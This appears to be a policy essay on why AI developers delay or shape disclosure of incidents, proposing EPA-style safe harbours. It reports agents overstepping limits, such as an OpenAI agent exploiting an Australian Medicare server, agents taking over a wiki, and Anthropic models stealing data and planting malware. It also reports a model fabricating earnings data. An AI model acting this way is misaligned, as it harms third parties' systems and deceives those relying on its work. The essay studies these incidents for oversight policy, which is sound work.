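AI developers could copy the separation between the body that collects reports and the body that punishes, but anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, whereas readers could easily guess which of a few frontier developers had lost control of 700 agents. A system for individual employees might work better, particularly since three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over information sharing. If an engineer could safely tell an outside body about an ignored alert, that would also raise *q* for the company.

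### The delayed notice to Australia

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from June 18, the US date of the intrusion.

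OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion for most of those 84 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and texts released to the Australian parliament in November, reports that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after staff found it in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A duty to report known incidents would therefore not have shortened roughly the first eight weeks of the delay, which were due to a failure of monitoring.

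The delay after that, at least 29 days, was a reporting decision. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". This is plausible, because staff had to find the incident in an enormous set of records and work out what the agent had seen. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't send a short warning first. The agent had found a way to run its own instructions on a government server, and anyone else could have used the same flaw while OpenAI investigated.

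In the simple model, a developer might wait because it hopes nobody will notice, or because the facts will look less alarming once it has checked them. OpenAI's email arrived a few days after the company admitted keeping quiet about another episode, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki. The dates alone can't show whether the admission prompted the email, because OpenAI may have finished its checks that week. Its internal messages could settle the question by showing when staff confirmed the intrusion and who decided to wait, but the documents released in Australia come from the government's side.

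Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not try to hide the intrusion. It emailed the agency before any public report of the intrusion, described what the agent had done and offered to brief the agency's security staff. But it sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they first saw it almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, was reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025, and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. By then, reporting late had already done OpenAI some harm.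 The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had publicly criticised the company, and a government taskforce was considering whether anyone had committed a crime.

The victim also had reasons to control the news. According to Information Age, the Services Australia official in charge of cybersecurity wrote on September 18 that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". He may have wanted time to check the agency's logs, although the portal had been offline for three days. Publicity about a breach can also embarrass a government. Outsiders cannot rely on victims to expose what a developer leaves out, so *q* is lower than one might expect from the number of victims.

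### Anthropic's disclosure of July 30

When OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic didn't know about three break-ins by its own models. It disclosed them on July 30 after searching its logs. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, blame a contractor for the models' accidental connection to the internet. They add that, months before the search, the models had stolen data from one outside company and planted malware in another.

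OpenAI's announcement could have increased what Anthropic stood to lose by not looking for failures. Companies that had read about Hugging Face had a new reason to look for AI agents in their own logs, so *q*, the chance of discovery, was probably higher. An outside discovery would also have harmed Anthropic more, because the company could no longer say that it had no reason to check. In the invented example, if *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the loss from an unknown failure rises from 60 to 90, the expected loss from not looking rises from 12 to 36, which is more than the loss of 30 from looking and reporting. Reporting may also have become less harmful to Anthropic, because the public was already comparing any new incident with a much larger attack.

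Anthropic's staff may have made no such calculation and searched only because they had read about a dangerous kind of failure and wanted to know whether they had it too. Either motive would lead to a search soon after OpenAI's announcement, so the timing does not favour either explanation. The case does show that a developer can search thoroughly and publish embarrassing results without a law that clearly requires it to.

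Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public would never have known about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents if the companies had stayed silent, because no independent institution would have found them. This is fair for Anthropic's break-ins, which went unnoticed for months. It is too strong for OpenAI's incident, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack first and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, and the article supports the federal FRONTIER Act. Even so, Anthropic's case is good evidence for the article's main concern, since the public learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found.

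### OpenAI's September framework

In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a disused wiki for German software developers. The researchers found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

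CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it. The company said the activity didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. In this case, the evidence linking exposure to the new policy is stronger than timing alone, because OpenAI announced the rules in response to the wiki report.

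OpenAI published the framework on September 16. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. An employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leaders. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* that an incident need not cause harm or be part of a pattern to qualify. This definition is much broader than California's legal one and would cover many near misses.

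| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | No fixed date |

The strictest deadlines apply to the incidents that probably do OpenAI the least harm when reported. Incidents that harmed another organisation have no deadline, and reporting them is likely to do OpenAI the most harm through lawsuits and bad publicity. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track. The six reports that OpenAI published with the framework did not include the Medicare intrusion, which it had recorded by mid-August. Tom's Hardware suggests that the six came from the faster tracks,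 which would explain the omission.

OpenAI has a good reason to treat these cases differently, because other attackers could exploit the flaw if it published a break-in before the victim had made repairs. That risk justifies delaying publication, but not delaying a warning to the victim. The framework could set a short deadline for the private warning, perhaps 72 hours, and a longer one for the public report. It does allow for a public notice before an investigation ends, though Fried and Sabin report that security, legal and other obligations can delay the details.

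A published policy changes OpenAI's incentives somewhat. If OpenAI misses its own deadlines, critics can point to the promise, and a state might call it misleading, as California has done with OpenAI's assurances about testing. An employee who wants a case disclosed can also cite a written rule. But OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on and whether to publish it, and the published terms don't provide for outside review of those decisions.

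### What the reports leave out

Incentives affect what developers report as well as how often they report. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe how companies can shape evidence about risk. Companies can do this without making false statements, by influencing which research takes place, limiting who sees the results, affecting how much people trust the evidence, and avoiding acknowledging a risk.

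The oldest of OpenAI's six cases dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the public heard of it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened. A late report can still help researchers, but customers may no longer use the model it describes, and an affected company may have deleted the logs it would need to check.

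A vague category can make an incident seem smaller or remove the need to report it. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki takeover because it decided that the takeover was not a "security incident". Its email to Services Australia concerned a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. The email then said that the model had used this access to read files and create a new one, but an official who read only the first part might not have realized that OpenAI's agent had already exploited the flaw.

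Reporting some failures may also do a developer less harm because it advertises what the developer's models can do. According to Reuters, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". That phrase may impress investors in a way that learning that staff let a test continue after an alert would not. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told them that the cause was a combination of weak controls and models that had improved faster than the company expected.

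OpenAI has not always chosen flattering failures, though. One of its six reports described a model that looked for leaked passwords for online services, failed to get the earnings data it needed, and made the data up. In another, a model uploaded a file in order to cite it, and the citation didn't work. Kwon told the Australian hearing that the breaches there were "not super sophisticated". These examples make both the company's models and its monitoring look unreliable.

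The larger problem is that readers cannot tell how the company selected the cases. OpenAI acknowledged that the six reports did not show how often such behaviour occurs or cover the full range of severity, so readers can't use them to judge whether the models are getting safer. Under the EPA's policy, companies mostly reported minor violations. A developer could likewise publish many small failures while its most serious cases stayed under investigation. A regular count of all flagged cases, showing how many are on each track and how long they have been there, would make this harder.

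### The case for a safe harbour

The safe harbours that GovAI wants governments to pilot would lower penalties, and so *R*, for developers that report early and candidly. When outsiders are unlikely to find a failure, heavy penalties may lead the developer to stay silent, and then nobody is penalised or learns anything. A lower penalty in return for a report gives the public information it would not otherwise get. It could also reassure lawyers at other developers who saw California turn OpenAI's voluntary admissions into allegations in its complaint.

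The objection to a safe harbour is that it excuses negligence. A developer could run a dangerous test with poor safeguards, let its agents break into a hospital's computer systems, and escape punishment by reporting the incident. Knowing this, it would have less reason to pay for better safeguards.

Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests a partial answer, making the discount no larger than necessary. Suppose that reporting costs a developer 30, of which 12 is a fine and 18 is lost business, while concealment costs 20 on average. If the government waives the whole fine, the developer reports, but a failure now costs it only 18 instead of 20. If the government cuts the fine to 2, reporting costs 20, and the developer has as much reason to prevent failures as it had when it hid them. A government couldn't estimate these costs so precisely, but it could start with a partial discount instead of full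 immunity and see whether developers report.

The rest of the answer depends on which conduct qualifies. The EPA's conditions are a useful starting point, and an AI version could include the following:

- The developer reports within a fixed time, before a victim, researcher or official has found the failure.
- The clock starts when a developer with adequate monitoring would have noticed, so a company cannot gain time by not looking.
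- The developer preserves its records and lets an independent investigator check that the report is complete. It loses all protection if it left out something important.
- The discount applies to government penalties only. Victims can still claim compensation, and the developer gives up anything it gained from the violation.
- There is no discount for recklessness, for ignoring a known warning, or for a failure the developer has already had and promised to fix.

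These conditions would have distinguished between cases in 2026 that a blanket immunity would treat alike. OpenAI could have used the safe harbour in late May, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. It would probably have lost that protection by the time of the Hugging Face attack because of how staff had handled the June 27 alert. The Medicare notice would have missed a 21-day deadline, even if the count had started as late as August 12. Anthropic reported its three break-ins before anyone else is known to have found them, but to qualify it would have had to show that adequate monitoring could not have caught them months earlier.

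That last condition would be the most disputed, because there is no agreed standard for adequate monitoring of AI agents. If regulators set the standard too high, few developers would qualify and the safe harbour would attract few reports. If they set it too low, a developer could keep poor records and still receive leniency. Regulators could begin with a few specific duties, such as recording every internet connection a test agent makes and having a person review any alert about one. A developer that skipped those steps would get no leniency for failing to notice an escape.
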